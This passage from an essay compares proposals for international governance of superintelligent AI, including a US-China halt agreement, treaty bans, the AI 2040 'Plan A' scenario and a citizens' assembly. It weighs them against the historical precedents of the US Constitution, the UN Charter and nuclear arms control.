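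The agreement would also restrict research, because better methods cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third each year. After four years at that rate, sixteen unmonitored chips could do work that required about 1,300 at the start.

Scher and colleagues draw on arms control, basing their proposal's preamble on the Non-Proliferation Treaty's and citing the international ban on blinding laser weapons as a precedent for preventing a dangerous technology. They recognise that the nuclear comparison is limited, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty has survived four more countries acquiring nuclear weapons, whereas they believe that a single superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone.

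The design does resemble the UN Charter in one respect. The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, because power over the agreement "reflects the underlying geopolitical realities". The Security Council has permanent members for the same reason. If both countries had to agree on everything, either could block action against itself. But other countries would not have to wait for the Council. Scher and colleagues expect members to respond to violations themselves, with measures ranging from sanctions to disrupting a project. In 1946, Wallace suggested much the same response to atomic violations.

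Either country could also prolong the ban by vetoing any move to relax it, whereas a veto in the Security Council usually prevents action. Whether this is good depends on how dangerous superintelligence is. Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions only after years of success in alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. If one government stayed unconvinced, the halt could last far longer than the other had expected.

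The main objection is that neither government is willing to sign. Scher and colleagues accept this, but think leaders would change their minds if they understood the danger. They propose starting with smaller steps to build confidence. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, by one of them, adds that private ownership of AI is also a difficulty.

*We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) argues for a permanent ban. Under its proposal, the United States would prohibit superintelligence at home and then seek an agreement with inspections, backed by export controls and sanctions. Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, thinks the narrow supply of advanced chips would make the ban enforceable. By September, in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Miotti urged governments not to wait for "another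 warning shot".

Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, wants Britain to ban superintelligence first and then build a coalition of states. His RUSI essay, *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, recalls that scientists on the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and went ahead only after calculating that this was extremely unlikely. No one has made a comparable calculation for superintelligence. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders has announced a bill that would direct the government to work with other countries to prevent superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

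Miotti and Browne both rely on precedents from the nuclear age and do not discuss how any lasting institution was founded. Miotti concedes that Washington has little interest in cooperation but replies that "the same was said about nuclear nonproliferation", and that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. This is only partly convincing, because nuclear deterrence may explain much of that record and the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their weapons. A ban on superintelligence would have to include the countries most able to build it.

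### Plan A and the missing decision rule

In *AI 2040*, a fictional scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, the United States and China agree in 2029 to delay superintelligence instead of banning it. They make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. They also make their data centres vulnerable to each other, so that if one country broke the deal, the other could destroy its computing power but would lose its own too. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, and Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) say it would have arrived in 2030 without the deal, which they call Plan A. They recommend the deal but do not predict it. They give it, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance, according to an interview by Rodriguez and Cox (2026).

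The threat of mutual destruction comes from the Cold War. When they introduce the scenario, Kokotajlo and colleagues compare their method to military war games and pandemic exercises, not to constitution-making. The blog post *Introducing Plan A* (2026) mentions the American Revolution, but only to ask what it would take for the AI transition to be remembered as "one of our country's finest hours".

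Plan A has no rule for settling disagreements between governments. In an episode set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that can keep learning after its release. Chinese regulators think this is safe, American regulators want to ban it, and the two presidents shout and threaten until they agree on a ban. Eventually, practices are banned everywhere if most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider them unsafe.

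The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that agreements are supposed to limit this kind of bargaining. It argues that governments would hesitate to give a rival the power to cripple their economy without knowing how disputes would be resolved before that power was used. A Plan A co-author replied that the team had debated how much structure to include, that even their loose version would be much better than the current situation, and that critics were welcome to suggest something better.

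Plan A leaves its voting rule for later, and the critique is right that this is a serious gap. Delegates in 1787 and 1945 fought hardest over who could outvote whom. The Dumbarton Oaks proposals also left the voting rule for later, and the resulting dispute nearly ended the San Francisco conference.

Another objection in the critique is that any rule acceptable to the United States would probably be unacceptable to China. The UN Charter suggests otherwise, since rival powers all accepted a rule that let each of them block decisions. If new AI training methods were legal until both governments agreed to ban them, either government could keep a dangerous method legal, whereas requiring both to approve a method before its use would let either block it. Scher and colleagues take this more cautious approach for medium-sized training runs, which could use only methods on an approved list.

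### A citizens' assembly

All these proposals leave the decisions to governments or experts. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, would ask the public first. She describes three stages:

1. AI systems such as ChatGPT, which had more than a billion monthly users by June 2026, would ask people what they want from AI and what it should never do. This could produce a draft global constitution for AI within months.
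2. People from around the world would discuss and correct the draft online, with AI systems moderating.
3. Local and national citizens' assemblies would debate it, ideally alongside referendums. A global assembly, which the UN might convene, could then approve, amend or replace it.

The later stages would take years, but if there isn't time for them, the first draft would still exist.

Each stage has some precedent. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group, drew up principles from the views of about 1,000 Americans. A model trained on them was less biased in some areas than one trained on Anthropic's own principles. Meta organised an online discussion among nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries. Yet a small team at Anthropic wrote the new constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, with advice from some outside experts and Claude itself.

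Landemore accepts that the people consulted in the first stage might not be representative, but argues that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that "we did not retroactively void those constitutions" but corrected the exclusion over time. The American case only partly supports this argument. Excluded people did eventually gain rights, but it took a civil war to end slavery, and the Senate still gives each state equal votes. If AI made founding rules much harder to change, later generations might not be able to correct them.

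AI systems could also distort what people tell them. Landemore cites an Economist investigation that compared 25 models with a survey of 88 countries and found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's. She suggests using several models to make their disagreements visible, but a few companies would still control all of them. This is why she wants human assemblies to make the final decisions.

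*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are good at weighing values and reviewing whether officials acted properly, but poorly suited to diagnosing a technical failure or responding quickly to an emergency. They could set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency. Applied to Landemore's proposal, this division of tasks would mean that citizens decide how much risk is acceptable and experts measure the risk.

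Landemore compares the result of an assembly to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce, though governments have sometimes faced consequences for ignoring it. She adds that countries that refuse to take part could lose access to chips or joint safety research. But governments and companies control those benefits, so the assembly would depend on the institutions it was supposed to guide.

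### Should people publish drafts now?

MacAskill, like Scher and colleagues, recommends preparing detailed proposals before they have political support, because a crisis might suddenly create demand for an agreement. The history mostly supports this advice. In 1787 and 1945, delegates mainly debated amendments to texts that a few people had prepared beforehand.

An early draft also needed political backing. Charles Pinckney's plan was as early as Virginia's but lacked a large state's delegation behind it. Private groups influenced the Charter mainly by getting officials to adopt their ideas, as Shotwell's Commission did. Even the best draft treaty on AI might therefore achieve little without a government's support.

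Drafts also had less effect on the most contested questions. Madison's did not prevent the states from getting equal votes in the Senate, and Hull's left the veto undecided. A draft AI treaty could settle definitions, inspection methods and how a council would work, but having a draft would not get China to accept 2 per cent of the votes.

The Virginians kept their draft private until the convention met, while the State Department published the Acheson–Lilienthal plan. Publication quickly exposed the weakness of denatured fuel, but it also annoyed Baruch and let Soviet officials read assurances meant for Americans. For AI, the benefits of publishing a draft probably outweigh these drawbacks while no negotiations are under way. Readers can find mistakes, such as the lack of a founders' test in MacAskill's treaty, before any government commits to the text.

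Drafts can become outdated, particularly if they set numerical limits. The Non-Proliferation Treaty left the details of inspections to separate agreements between each country and the IAEA. Scher and colleagues expect a real AI treaty to handle many of their draft's thresholds the same way.

### Who would decide, who could block and what would be fixed

| Proposal | Who would be in the room | Who could block | What would be fixed |
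|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill's convention | The United States and countries that pause | The United States; others could only refuse to sign | Treaties on AI, weapons, space and other new issues |
| Intelsat for AGI | Nine founders, with later members | The United States alone, or any four other founders | Shares and voting rules, until permanent terms replace them |
| Baruch Plan for AI | Trump and Xi first, then other countries | The United States or China | A ban on superintelligence and limits on concentrated power |
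| Draft halt agreement | The United States and China, perhaps joined by others | Either, if both must agree | A halt until superintelligence appears safe |
| Miotti's ban | The United States and willing countries | No one formally, but a capable country could stay out | A ban on superintelligence |
| Plan A | Mainly the United States and China, with research public | Whoever has enough bargaining power | Open research and vulnerable data centres |
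| Landemore's assembly | Members of the public, with AI companies running the first stage | No one, since the result is not binding | Principles that later stages can change |

The American government could block or ignore every one of these proposals. China has comparable power in the plans built around a US-China deal, but would have almost none in MacAskill's. Most other countries could stay out, as Rhode Island did, but could not stop the rest from going ahead.

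AI companies have no formal vote in any of the proposals, although they own the technology. MacAskill would hire them as contractors, and Landemore would rely on them to consult the public. If a leading company refused to cooperate, its government would have to compel it, and for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that is the US government.
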